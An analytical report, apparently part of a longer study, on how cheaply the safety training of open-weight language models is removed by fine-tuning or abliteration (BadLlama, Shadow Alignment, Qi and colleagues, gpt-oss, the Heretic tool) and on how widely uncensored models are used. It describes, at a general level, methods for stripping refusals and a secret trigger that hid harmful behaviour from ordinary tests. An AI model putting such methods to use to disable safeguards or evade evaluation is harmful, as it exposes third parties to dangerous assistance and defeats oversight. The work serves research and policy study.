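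Dolphin spread in large part because it is in the library of Ollama, a program that downloads open-weight models and runs them on a home computer with one command. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found Dolphin behind 30% of the public applications it identified as using uncensored models. It attributes this lead mainly to Ollama's convenience and secondarily to Hartford's large output. Programmers who wanted a model that seldom refused could use Dolphin without knowing how it was made. Venice, a company that sells access to AI models, later commissioned its own version of Dolphin.

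By December 2025, Ollama listed 3.5 million downloads of Dolphin 3, 852,400 of a smaller Dolphin based on Microsoft's Phi, and 774,900 of the Mixtral version, up from 441,500 on its *dolphin-mixtral* page in November 2024. WizardLM-Uncensored had far fewer downloads. Ollama's *WizardLM Uncensored* page showed 53,500 more than a year after the model's last update there. On Hugging Face, where Hartford's group was then called Cognitive Computations, *WizardLM-7B-Uncensored* had 1,441 downloads in the month to late March 2025, and *WizardLM-13B-Uncensored* had 606 in the month to mid-April.

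As with Stable Diffusion, download counts don't show how many people downloaded these models. The largest count, for Dolphin 3, is also the hardest to interpret as demand for fewer refusals. Ollama describes the older Dolphins as uncensored, but it doesn't use the word for Dolphin 3. Both Ollama and Cognitive Computations' *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B* page present the model as a general-purpose assistant for coding, mathematics and other tasks. Many people who downloaded it may have wanted a free model that worked well on their own computer and never tested what it would refuse.

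It is also unclear how much capability the early models lost. No published benchmark seems to compare WizardLM-Uncensored or the first Dolphins with the models they came from. Hartford kept the training examples that had nothing to do with refusals or bias, so the loss was probably small. Users who chose these models over ChatGPT probably gave up more capability. Thompson judged that even Open Assistant, which 13,500 volunteers helped build, couldn't quite match ChatGPT's quality.

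404 Media's *260 million AI company releases chatbot that gives detailed instructions on murder* reported that Mistral had published a chat model in September 2023 that the company said had no moderation mechanisms. One Slashdot reader, who was using a version of WizardLM-Uncensored himself, couldn't see why this was news when Hugging Face was already "jam-packed" with uncensored models. Unlike those models, Mistral's was released by the company that had trained it. Mistral's decision fits the prediction by Jagadeesan and colleagues that newcomers, which face less scrutiny, will take more risks than established companies. It is weaker evidence that customers force developers to loosen their models, because Mistral was a new company with no earlier chat model to loosen.

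## What it costs to undo safety training: Llama 2-Chat and gpt-oss

Hartford made his first uncensored models by leaving refusals out of the training examples, where many had ended up by accident. Llama 2-Chat was a harder target because Meta had deliberately trained it to refuse harmful requests. Meta released this family of open-weight chat models in July 2023, in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. Its paper, *Llama 2* (2023), describes three stages of safety training. Meta first trained the models on hostile prompts paired with safe answers. It then trained a separate model to score answers for safety and rewarded the chat models for high scores. Finally, it had the chat models write answers under an instruction to be safe and responsible, and trained them to give similar answers without the instruction.

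According to *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023), Meta hired more than 350 people for just the first stage of its safety work on Llama 2-Chat and spent several months looking for weaknesses. By the end of 2023, several groups of researchers had undone the safety training, two of them for less than $200.

### Four experiments from late 2023

In all four, the researchers fine-tuned a model on examples in which an assistant complied with requests that the model would normally refuse.

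Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, fine-tuned all three sizes of Llama 2-Chat. Their $200 budget covered training examples written by another model and the rent for a single graphics processor. To measure the effect, they compiled 783 harmful requests in seven categories, including weapons, cybercrime and harassment. The original 70B model refused 744 of them (95%), while the fine-tuned version refused five (0.6%). A human annotator read all of the fine-tuned model's answers to catch refusals that an automatic search for stock phrases had missed.

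Lermen and colleagues also tested a simple jailbreak prompt on a separate set of 520 harmful instructions. The original models still refused between 35% and 55% of them, while the fine-tuned 7B and 70B models, given the same jailbreak, refused none. Someone with the weights could therefore get compliance much more reliably than someone with only that prompt.

Gade and colleagues, an overlapping team, removed the safety training from the 13B model, also for less than $200. Refusals on the 520 instructions fell from 99% to 2%, and to zero when the model had three tries. They also tested a version of WizardLM-Uncensored built on Llama 2, which was then the top-ranked uncensored model of its size on Hugging Face's leaderboard. It refused 13% of the instructions on the first try. On the 783 requests, three contractors judged the answers without knowing which model had written them. WizardLM-Uncensored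 followed 60 to 80% of the requests in each category, while the researchers' model followed about 99.5% in most categories and 90% for hate speech. Hobbyists were therefore downloading a less thoroughly uncensored model than a research team could make for under $200. Neither team published its altered weights.

*Shadow Alignment* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports the same outcome in eight models from five organisations, including Chinese developers and one in the United Arab Emirates, so the effect is not limited to Meta's models. Each model took 100 examples and about one hour of processor time. The share of answers that broke safety rules rose from between 0% and 25.5%, depending on the model, to between 98% and 99.5%. With 50 examples, Llama 2-Chat 13B reached 93%.

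The fourth experiment used a hosted model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Customers could upload examples to fine-tune a private copy, but they had no access to the weights. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, uploaded ten harmful examples and paid less than $0.20. They tested the result on 330 requests that Meta's or OpenAI's policies prohibited, and GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The share of answers with the worst score rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Llama 2-Chat 7B, ten examples raised the share from 0.3% to 50%, and fifty raised it to 80%.

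A hosted model that customers can fine-tune thus has some of the weakness of open weights, although the provider can still inspect what customers upload. Inspection had mixed results. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged only 17 of 100 harmful requests that Qi and colleagues used as training examples, while GPT-4, given a detailed policy to apply, flagged every one. But the researchers then wrote ten examples with no harmful content, which passed every check they tried. Fine-tuning on those ten still raised the share of worst-scoring answers from 0% to 87.3%.

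Testing the finished model isn't a complete defence either. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that looked nearly normal on the ordinary test, where 4.2% of its answers got the worst score, but 63.3% did when they added a secret trigger to the same requests. They reported their findings to OpenAI before publishing, so its service may have become harder to abuse, and OpenAI could shut down an offending copy.

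### Losing safety training by accident

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the same models on popular collections of general instructions and answers, the kind of harmless data a company might use to make a model more helpful. The models became less safe, even though this training was not meant to remove their safeguards. The share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers that received the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% with one collection and from 4.5% to 23.9% with another. For Llama 2-Chat 7B, the share rose from under 1% to 16.1% and 12.1%. Adding a component for understanding images to Llama 2-Chat 7B raised the share from zero to 18.8%.

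This is far less damage than deliberate removal causes, and the researchers weren't sure why it happens. The new training may partly overwrite the old, or training a model to be generally helpful may work against training it to refuse. Whichever harmless data the researchers used, the models gave harmful answers more often to requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than to other requests.

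Mixing a few hundred examples of good refusals into the harmless data cut the share for GPT-3.5 Turbo from 31.8% to about 20%, still well above its level before fine-tuning. Increasing the number of examples from 500 to 1,000 brought no further improvement.

A company that customizes a model for high school students, for example, could therefore weaken its safeguards without noticing. Restoring them takes extra examples and testing, which is the development tax that Leike described. A small firm in a hurry may well skip that work, especially if its customers never ask questions that would expose the problem. Competition could then weaken safeguards even if no customer asked for fewer refusals.

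For the same reason, the number of altered models that refuse less is a poor measure of demand for unrestricted models. Some of the many fine-tuned models on Hugging Face comply with harmful requests only because their developers trained them for an ordinary task, such as summarizing contracts, and didn't check whether the safeguards still worked.

### Why removal costs so little

Safety training is cheap to undo because it leaves most of a model's knowledge in place. Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), concluded that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and rarely changes the abilities themselves. Someone who removes the wrapper doesn't have to teach the model any chemistry or programming.

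The 2023 experiments support this explanation. Yang and colleagues' altered models complied with requests involving illegal activity, hate speech and malware, although none of these topics appeared in the 100 examples used to alter them. The examples were all in English, but two of the models also gave harmful answers to at least 88% of the same questions in French and Chinese. Lermen and colleagues left copyright violations out of their examples and found that most refusals on that subject disappeared too. A few examples seem to have been enough because they changed a general tendency to refuse. If safety training had taught the models to refuse each topic separately, an attacker would probably have had to undo it topic by topic.

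Qi and colleagues' ten-example attack on Llama 2-Chat 7B needed only five training steps, meaning the software adjusted the weights five times. This is another sign that the habit of refusing is shallow.

Gade and colleagues estimated that the computing for Llama 2's 13B version cost about $553,000, at $1.50 per processor-hour. This is more than 2,700 times their own budget, but it covers the whole model, most of which has nothing to do with safety. Meta hasn't published a dollar figure for its safety work. As a rough guess, if the 350 people had each worked one 40-hour week at $15 an hour, their wages would have come to $210,000, about a thousand times the cost of removing the safeguards. The real figure was presumably higher, since the work went on for months. The ratio is similar for data, since Yang and colleagues estimated that Meta used about 100,000 safety examples, and 100 examples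 were enough to undo their effect.

Removing safety training kept getting cheaper. In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) removed the refusals from Llama 3 70B, Meta's next large model, in 45 minutes on one processor for under $2.50. The 8B version took five minutes and less than $0.50, or half an hour on a free online service. These prices cover only processor time. Volkov reused examples from the earlier projects, and someone without them would have to write or generate their own.

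Sharing the result is just as easy. Volkov's changes fit in a file of under 100 megabytes that anyone could add to their own copy of Llama 3. Others had already posted a good uncensored version of Llama 3 70B, made by abliteration, 20 days after Meta released the model.

Volkov and most of the researchers who ran the two $200 experiments worked at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous uses of AI. They wanted developers to think harder before releasing weights, so they had some reason to stress how easy it is to remove safety training. But Yang's team, based in California and China, and Qi's, based mainly at American universities, had no part in those projects and also found that removal is easy. OpenAI later confirmed this on one of its own models.

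### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, two open-weight models. Developers had usually judged the safety of such models by how often the released version refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), all at OpenAI, argued in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this tests the wrong model, because a determined attacker will alter the released version first. Before the release, they altered the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, themselves.

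Wallace and colleagues began by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and after minor adjustments to the training, the model kept its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They don't report what this step cost.

They then tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They imagined an attacker who has technical skill, can collect specialist data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's own training system, gave the model a web browser and added specialist biology data. They compared the result with OpenAI's hosted model o3 and with three strong open-weight models from Chinese developers.

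In biology, much of the improvement came from removing refusals, which had hidden knowledge the model already had. On one set of long questions about making biological weapons, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, and the altered model beat the human experts' 20%. The altered model still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that skill. It scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and below it on the other three. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, ran four more tests and found the altered model about level with o3 on average.

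The original model never declined any of the cybersecurity test problems, so there were no refusals to remove. Extra training on 264 hacking puzzles barely improved its performance, which remained below o3's. Neither model could break into any of five simulated computer networks without hints.

OpenAI rates a model's biology capability "High" if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the altered model fell short of High in both fields. OpenAI also found that on most biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already did about as well as gpt-oss.

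Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they had little specialist data, gave the model only simple tools and didn't try restoring the hazardous text that OpenAI had filtered out of its training data. A better-equipped attacker might get further, so "worst case" is a slight overstatement. Most of the tests also used harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. But the researchers didn't give the rival open-weight models the same treatment, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those models already were and overestimated how much danger gpt-oss would add.

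Comparing models with their rivals also raises a problem that better testing wouldn't solve. If every developer asks only whether its model is much more dangerous than what is already public, a series of small steps can lead to a dangerous model without any single release looking reckless. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say that developers should consider absolute risk too. They also thought that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open-weight models might reach the High threshold. This competitive pressure exists whether or not customers mind refusals, because what one company feels able to release depends partly on what the others have already released.

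### Making safeguards harder to remove

Several research groups have tried to make models tamper-resistant through extra training before release. One method, called circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful requests while leaving its processing of ordinary ones alone. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed these methods and concluded that attackers could consistently undo them within several hundred training steps, and often within a few dozen. That is far more than the five steps Qi and colleagues needed, but it is still a small job. Another well-known method, TAR, was resource-intensive and delicate to run. Outside tests found that it struggled against fine-tuning and made models less fluent and less capable at unrelated tasks.

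O'Brien's team, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tried to keep the dangerous knowledge out of models from the start. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. The filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list linked to biological threats. The stricter version discarded all of these, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In the milder version, a small classifier rechecked some of the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored those that seemed harmless.

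The researchers then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on text about biological threats. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (word fragments), over ten times as long as the best existing defences lasted. Filtering did not lower their scores on unrelated tests. It used less than 1% of the computing needed for training and took 80 processors about a day and a half, which would cost just under $6,000 at an assumed $2 per processor-hour.

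The 300 million tokens were also only about 1/1,800 of the models' original training text. A richer attacker could train for longer and then share the resulting model, so raising the price of removal helps only if no one is both able and willing to pay it.

Filtering also has a weakness that attackers can exploit without fine-tuning. A model that never learned a dangerous fact can still use it when someone puts it in the prompt or a search tool finds it. Circuit breaking helped against this, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining it with filtering. But none of the defences they tested, alone or together, held up when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the missing information.

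Their models were also small and deliberately basic. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half the questions on a public multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, and used the rest of its computing budget on filtering. A much larger model might infer some of the missing knowledge from the biology that the filter leaves in, but tests on a model with 6.9 billion weights can't show whether it would.

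The gpt-oss results suggest that partial filtering may achieve little. OpenAI had removed some hazardous text and cut several biology collections by about half. To see the effect, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a version of o4-mini whose refusals they had removed. o4-mini is a hosted model of similar general ability, and OpenAI hadn't cut its biology data in this way. gpt-oss was no worse at biology than its general ability would predict. This may be because a model can still learn a fact it reads ten times instead of twenty, but that is only a guess, since the two studies differ in many ways, including the size of the models.

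Filtering also suits some safeguards much better than others. Knowledge of how to make a virus more infectious is fairly specialized, and hardly any customers would miss it. Lermen and colleagues pointed out that filtering doesn't help when the same ability has good and bad uses, and most refusals that annoy people involve such abilities. A model that writes good fiction can write erotica or a murder scene, and one that writes persuasive business letters can write a scam. Removing the text that teaches these skills would make the model worse for everyone, as Stability AI's filter did when it removed ordinary photographs of people.

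This division is convenient for developers, who can use filtering to protect third parties from the worst uses of a model with very little effect on ordinary customers. They would still rely on safety training for the refusals that novelists and role-players complain about, and anyone with the weights can undo that training.

### What the user gives up

If removal costs a few dollars at most, the main drawback for a user is any loss of ability in the model. The experiments measured this by giving standard tests to the original and altered models. The table shows some results, including the largest average gain and the largest average loss that Yang and colleagues found. All scores are out of 100.

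| Study | Model | Test | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 70B | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 62 | 63 |
| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 70B | Choosing the likeliest ending to a passage | 82 | 83 |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 13B | Average of six tests | 55.8 | 55.1 |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 13B | School mathematics | 43.1 | 40.6 |
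| Yang and colleagues | InternLM 7B | Average of six tests | 46.2 | 48.8 |
| Yang and colleagues | Vicuna 7B | Average of six tests | 49.5 | 48.5 |
| Yang and colleagues | Baichuan 2 7B | Everyday physical reasoning | 74.1 | 67.8 |

Removing safety training hardly changes average test scores, but scores on individual tests change more, in both directions. Baichuan 2 7B lost six points on physical reasoning but gained eight on a set of hard reasoning problems. Yang and colleagues suggested that safety training might have held some models back and that removing it restored their ability. That may be true, but swings of this size in both directions could also be mostly noise. Gade and colleagues found their model slightly worse on most of eight tests and slightly better on one, and Volkov found very little loss in Llama 3.

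These tests mostly use short answers that a program can mark, so they could miss damage that a user would notice, such as rambling or self-contradiction in a long conversation. Refusal rates don't reveal it either because, as Volkov pointed out, a model can score well on a test of compliance while producing gibberish. Two checks on longer answers are reassuring, though neither is conclusive. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 and an automatic scoring model compare replies to everyday requests and found no clear difference between the original and altered models. Gade and colleagues had one person rate the usefulness of answers to harmful requests. The rater found WizardLM-Uncensored moderately helpful and rated the researchers' model between moderately and very helpful.

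Careful removal of safeguards seems to lower a model's score on a typical test by about a point, and possibly not at all. Users lose more by having to rely on an open-weight model in the first place. OpenAI's altered gpt-oss kept its general ability but still trailed o3 on most of OpenAI's tests, and o3 was available to anyone willing to pay for it and accept its refusals.

Lermen and colleagues noted that a 70B model needs at least 35 gigabytes of graphics memory even when heavily compressed, which is more than most home computers have. People who use a model small enough for a laptop instead lose far more capability from its size than from the removal of its refusals.

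## Heretic and the automation of safeguard removal

By 2024, removing the refusals from an open-weight model cost a few dollars at most, but it still required knowing how language models work internally. Anyone else had to find a model that someone had already altered. In November 2025 a free program called Heretic reduced the job to a single command. Its creator, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, was a German software developer who had studied mathematics at Heidelberg and did independent AI research from Bhopal, India, until his death in November 2026.

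Heretic's release works as a natural experiment because it sharply reduced the skill needed to remove safeguards without changing the models or their safety training. If a lack of skill had been keeping people away from uncensored models, use of those models should have jumped soon after the release.

### How Heretic works

Heretic automates abliteration, a technique that grew out of *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). The paper showed that a chat model's refusals depend largely on one pattern, or direction, in its internal activity. When the researchers suppressed this pattern, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests mostly stopped refusing, and when they added it, the models refused harmless requests. Abliteration edits the weights to make the suppression permanent, with no further training.

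*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a distinct direction for each. Refusals on grounds of safety or content policy resembled each other more than they resembled refusals of vague requests or of tasks the model couldn't do. The directions had a common core, but removing one of them left other components of refusal in place.

Altered models still refuse some requests, though far fewer than unaltered ones. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) tested 20 altered models on unsafe prompts and found that they complied with about 74%, compared with 19% for unaltered models.

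*Heretic-Entwickler Philipp Emanuel Weidmann ist tot*, an obituary from the German technology publisher Heise, reports that Heretic is designed to impair a model's other abilities as little as possible. Heretic became the most widely used abliteration tool within a year.

### The Financial Times and Alice tests

For a report in May 2026, the Financial Times used Heretic to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. The altered model stated the lethal dose of the poison ricin, a subject the original had refused to discuss. The newspaper and Alice, an AI security company, also tested an altered version of Google's Gemma 3, which answered a question about spreading chlorine gas through a crowded room, wrote code to steal credit card details and wrote stories describing child sexual abuse. The report also appeared in The Irish Times as *AI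 guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*.

Alice has tested models for AI developers and sells security services, so it benefits when companies worry about unsafe models. But there is little reason to doubt its results, which match what academic researchers had found since 2023. Google didn't dispute them and called abliteration "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

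The tests are weaker evidence about how much harm an altered model could do. Toxicology references already list the lethal dose of ricin, and a model that answers a question about chlorine may answer it badly. The newspaper doesn't report how accurate the answers were or how many prompts it tried. Accuracy doesn't matter for the abuse stories, because writing them is itself the harm.

The skill needed to remove safeguards had fallen more than the time, since Volkov had needed only 45 minutes to strip them from a large Llama model in 2024. Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times that removal had once taken a more informed and persistent person but was now much easier for the average person. Alice's chief executive, Noam Schwartz, told NPR that anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop could do it. That is plausible for small models,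 but large ones need far more memory than a cheap laptop has.

Heretic also shortened the wait for uncensored versions of new models. Hobbyists took 20 days to post a good uncensored Llama 3 70B in 2024, while Weidmann said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

Google responded by pointing to the safety evaluations it runs before launching an open model. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said that it assesses what its open models can do and doesn't release versions that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it can sufficiently reduce that risk. Both responses describe checks made before release. OpenAI ran a similar check when it altered gpt-oss itself to see how dangerous the model could become. Neither Google nor Meta made its models refuse less in response. As with Stable Diffusion, a user annoyed by Gemma's refusals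 can remove them and keep using Gemma, so Google has little to gain by reducing them.

Ethayarajh doubted that developers could solve the problem by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, as OpenAI partly did for gpt-oss. He thought this might make a model too "naive" to notice malicious use. The objection is serious for hosted models, which need to recognize a bad request to decline it. It matters less for open weights, because a malicious user can suppress the refusal anyway.

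### Counting uncensored models

The most detailed evidence about what Heretic changed comes from 10a Labs, which in 2026 mapped how people produce uncensored models, distribute them and build software on them. Its researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and reviewed everything published by 15 prolific producers. They found 17,727 repositories, the pages on which people publish a model's files. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted these and rejected about 30% as irrelevant.

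The remaining 12,360 repositories dated from January 2024 to early March 2026. They comprised 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 repackaged copies, 547 blends of several models and 178 malicious datasets. Repackaged copies are usually compressed to fit on a home computer. Sokhansanj had earlier counted 8,608 altered repositories.

Making the models and repackaging them are mostly separate activities. 10a Labs identified at least 1,055 producers and 1,011 repackagers, and only 24% of the producers did both. Most producers are occasional hobbyists, and 61% published a single model. Repackaging is much more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of the copies. The largest of them takes requests from the public. Because other people hold these copies, deleting an original does little to make the model unavailable.

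Production of original models rose from about 89 a month in the 22 months before Heretic's release to about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. No Heretic models appeared in October 2025, but 132 appeared in November, more than half of that month's originals. Their share was 54% in early 2026. The total number of producers grew from roughly 640 to 1,055, with new producers arriving about three times as fast as before.

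Heretic users were also less likely to stop after one model. About 49% did, compared with 69 to 75% of people who used fine-tuning methods. Heretic users made an average of 4.6 models each, although a few enthusiasts raised this average. One account used Heretic on 72 model families in 79 days.

Heretic can't explain the whole increase. If its share stayed near 54%, people were still making about 155 models a month by other means, well above the earlier average of 89. Some of those may be unlabelled Heretic models, since 21% of all the originals give no indication of the method used. The earlier average also covers almost two years and would hide any growth towards the end of that period, so the true jump in November 2025 was probably smaller than the rise from 89 to 338.

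The search method may have further exaggerated the increase. A keyword search finds models whose makers say what they did, so if Heretic's users label their work more consistently than earlier hobbyists did, part of the increase reflects models becoming easier to find. The researchers also counted repositories rather than distinct sets of weights.

The study relied on one pass by one AI classifier and didn't check its decisions against human judgement or measure its error rate. A steady error rate wouldn't produce a sudden one-month jump, so this matters less for the trend than for the totals. The study also covers only public pages on Hugging Face and GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. It leaves out private projects and Chinese equivalents such as ModelScope and Gitee, where many more uncensored models may exist.

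### Software built on uncensored models

The release of a new model on Hugging Face doesn't show that anyone wants it. To study use, 10a Labs searched GitHub for software that runs on uncensored models, recommends them or selects them by default. From 44,705 candidates it identified 1,643 applications. General chatbots made up 37%, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs 16% each. Sexual role-play and storytelling accounted for 92 applications, under 6%. That share is surprisingly small given the history of AI Dungeon and Replika, but people who want such stories can use a general chatbot or a commercial service, and few would write their own software.

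The study classed 411 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, but the category is broad. It includes hacking, fraud and malware, as well as any content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could describe much of what people want uncensored models for. There were 257 cybersecurity tools and nine dedicated malware generators, so even if all of these were malicious, at least 145 of the 411 would be something else. The researchers called the other 75% ambiguous because the software could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. For example, a program that finds weaknesses in a network can help both the network's owner and an attacker.

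Most of the applications also seem to have few users. Together they had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's version of bookmarks, or an average of about seven each. Just 109 applications, all running on one producer's models, had more than a third of the stars. The number of applications is therefore a better measure of how many programmers experimented with uncensored models than of how many people use the results.

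### Whether the cost of removal was holding demand back

Programmers were publishing about 30 applications built with uncensored models each month in mid-2024, and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began to speed up in mid-2025, several months before Heretic suddenly made it easy to produce such models in November.

This is good evidence that a shortage of people able to remove safeguards didn't hold application builders back. They need only one uncensored model that is good enough and easy to install, and someone else can make it. Dolphin alone accounted for 30% of the applications. Hundreds of new Heretic models a month add little for a programmer who is satisfied with Dolphin.

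10a Labs credits the growth to easier installation, particularly through Ollama. The setup notes of 43% of the applications mention Ollama, while 14% mention downloading a model directly from Hugging Face. Removing safeguards already cost almost nothing, and Ollama made it more convenient for users to switch.

The timing doesn't fit this explanation perfectly. Ollama offered Dolphin well before mid-2025, and the Mixtral version was already popular by November 2024, so installation had been easy for at least half a year before the applications took off. 10a Labs refers to Ollama's "maturation", which could mean a larger catalogue or more programmers who knew how to use it, but such gradual changes are hard to date. The setup notes show which tool the programmers chose, but not whether they would have built the same software without it.

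Better models may also have contributed to the acceleration. The share of new uncensored repositories based on Chinese models rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, shortly before or during the acceleration. Most of these were versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Producers also favored small models. Models with 3 to 8 billion weights, which run on ordinary laptops and home graphics cards, accounted for 41% of all the repositories. If small models became good enough for real projects around then, programmers had more reason to use them, whether censored or not.

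AI coding assistants may also have helped more programmers build AI software of every kind. 10a Labs reports no comparable count of applications that use ordinary open-weight models. If those also grew fivefold over the same period, the growth in uncensored applications would not show a rise in demand for fewer refusals in particular. People also delete abandoned projects, which makes the counts for earlier months too low.

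The monthly figures for applications run only to late 2025, so a delayed effect from Heretic remains possible. A programmer might take months to notice a new model and build something with it. Heretic could also have mattered to people who wanted an uncensored version of a particular model, perhaps the newest, rather than any uncensored model.

This evidence suggests that removing safeguards was not too hard for application builders. It is plausible, but unproven, that installation was too hard. If convenience matters this much, the safeguards on open models have depended partly on how awkward it is to run a model at home. Running one may keep getting easier even if nobody invents a better way to remove refusals. Programmers had already connected 110 of the applications to the messaging service Telegram, where people can chat with an uncensored model without installing it.

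It is harder to establish what those people want from the models, though the NPR report gives a few examples. Several people on X said they had used abliterated models to make pornography. Someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives for an attack on Trump Tower. Alice found a user on a cybercrime forum recommending Heretic to someone who wanted help with scam calls.

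The report also mentions legitimate uses, such as security research and law enforcement simulations of terrorist attacks. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska, was less worried about the information than about the tone of some abliterated models, which cheerfully congratulated users on plans to build a bomb. For an isolated person, that encouragement might be more dangerous than the instructions. Suppressing a model's refusals leaves its training to be friendly and supportive in place, so the model isn't neutral.

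### Weidmann's claims and reasons

Weidmann told the Financial Times that people had used Heretic to make more than 3,500 models, which others had downloaded 13 million times. That is about 3,700 downloads per model, though probably a few models were popular and a great many were hardly used. By the time of his death he was claiming over 100 million downloads on Hugging Face alone. These are his own figures, and he had an interest in his tool looking popular.

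His count of models is also hard to reconcile with the 10a Labs study, whose monthly rates imply about 800 original Heretic models by early March 2026, roughly two months before the newspaper published his figure of 3,500. Production may have accelerated in the spring, or the researchers' search may have missed many models. He may also have counted repackaged copies. The researchers found an average of 2.4 copies per original, so 800 originals would come to about 2,700 models in all, much closer to his figure. If he did count copies, there would be far fewer than 3,500 distinct models, and each would have more downloads than his figures imply.

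Weidmann objected to a few AI companies setting the limits for everyone, which he told NPR "creates a stifling intellectual climate that I do not want to work in". He compared a language model to a search engine, an information tool with many uses, and saw criminal use as a consequence of models being tools.

The comparison works best for facts that anyone can look up, such as the lethal dose of ricin. A search engine finds existing documents, but a model can also write new code, adapt a plan to the user's circumstances and explain why the last attempt failed. So whether Weidmann was right depends on how much a model adds to what a user could find without it, which varies by subject and increases as models improve.

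Heretic addresses only part of Weidmann's other worry, that the powerful would keep unrestricted models for themselves, because it works only on open weights. OpenAI and Anthropic still hold the weights of their strongest models and can use them without the restrictions they place on customers. Heretic narrows the gap between the public and AI companies only to the extent that companies publish their models' weights. It also gives the same access to people who would use it to harm others, and Weidmann's argument includes no way to distinguish them from other users.

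In his last GitHub post, published on 28 November 2026, he wrote that he feared people would increasingly view everything through AI, and he called the effort to shape it independently "nothing less than the fight for humanity in you". The Free Press Journal's *German AI Researcher Found Dead In Locked Room At Bhopal Home* quotes the post.

An abliterated model is a poor example of this independence. Heretic makes a model answer questions it used to refuse and is designed to change little else, so the answers still reflect the developer's choice of training data and its judgement of what a good answer looks like. A Chinese or American company's political slant can remain unchanged after the edit, and changing it would take further training on different answers.

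## How large the demand is: Hugging Face, OpenRouter and Chatbot Arena

Hobbyists now publish thousands of uncensored models, but some of those on Hugging Face may never be used. Nobody has counted the people who use these models, and doing so would be hard because much of that use happens on private computers. Researchers have instead counted downloads, studied what people do with open-weight models through a commercial service, and measured how people react when an ordinary chatbot refuses their requests.

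### Downloads from Hugging Face

For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for models whose names, tags or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored" or "unfiltered". By 9 September 2025 he had found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts, with 43.1 million downloads in total. That is only slightly more than the 38.4 million downloads of one popular model with its safeguards in place, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The top five accounts received 61% of the uncensored models' downloads, and the top twenty received 86%.

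Sokhansanj tested 20 of these models and five unaltered ones with 50 unsafe requests and had GPT-5 grade the answers. GPT-5's grades matched his judgement of whether the model had complied on 299 of 300 sample answers. In the journal version of the paper, the altered models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. Another version gives 74% for the altered models.

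Sokhansanj chose the 20 models partly because they looked altered, so the test doesn't show that all 8,608 are. Some of the "unsafe" requests would be lawful speech in most countries, such as a poem praising Tibetan independence and a post questioning the Chinese Communist Party's role in the Cultural Revolution. He added these because Chinese rules restrict such material. Someone who downloads an uncensored model to discuss the Cultural Revolution isn't trying to get around a safeguard that protects other people.

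### Why two counts differ by a factor of four

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported much larger numbers from data collected two months earlier. It found 11,598 uncensored models with an average of 15,461 downloads each, which implies about 179 million downloads in total.

| | *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data collected up to | 9 September 2025 | 1 July 2025 |
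| How they found models | Keywords | Keywords and lists, then a classifier |
| What they counted | Models whose labels suggest weakened safeguards | Models without effective safeguards, including those that never had any |
| Models or repositories | 8,608 | 11,598 |
| Average downloads | About 5,500, where recorded | 15,461 |
| Total downloads | 43.1 million | About 179 million |

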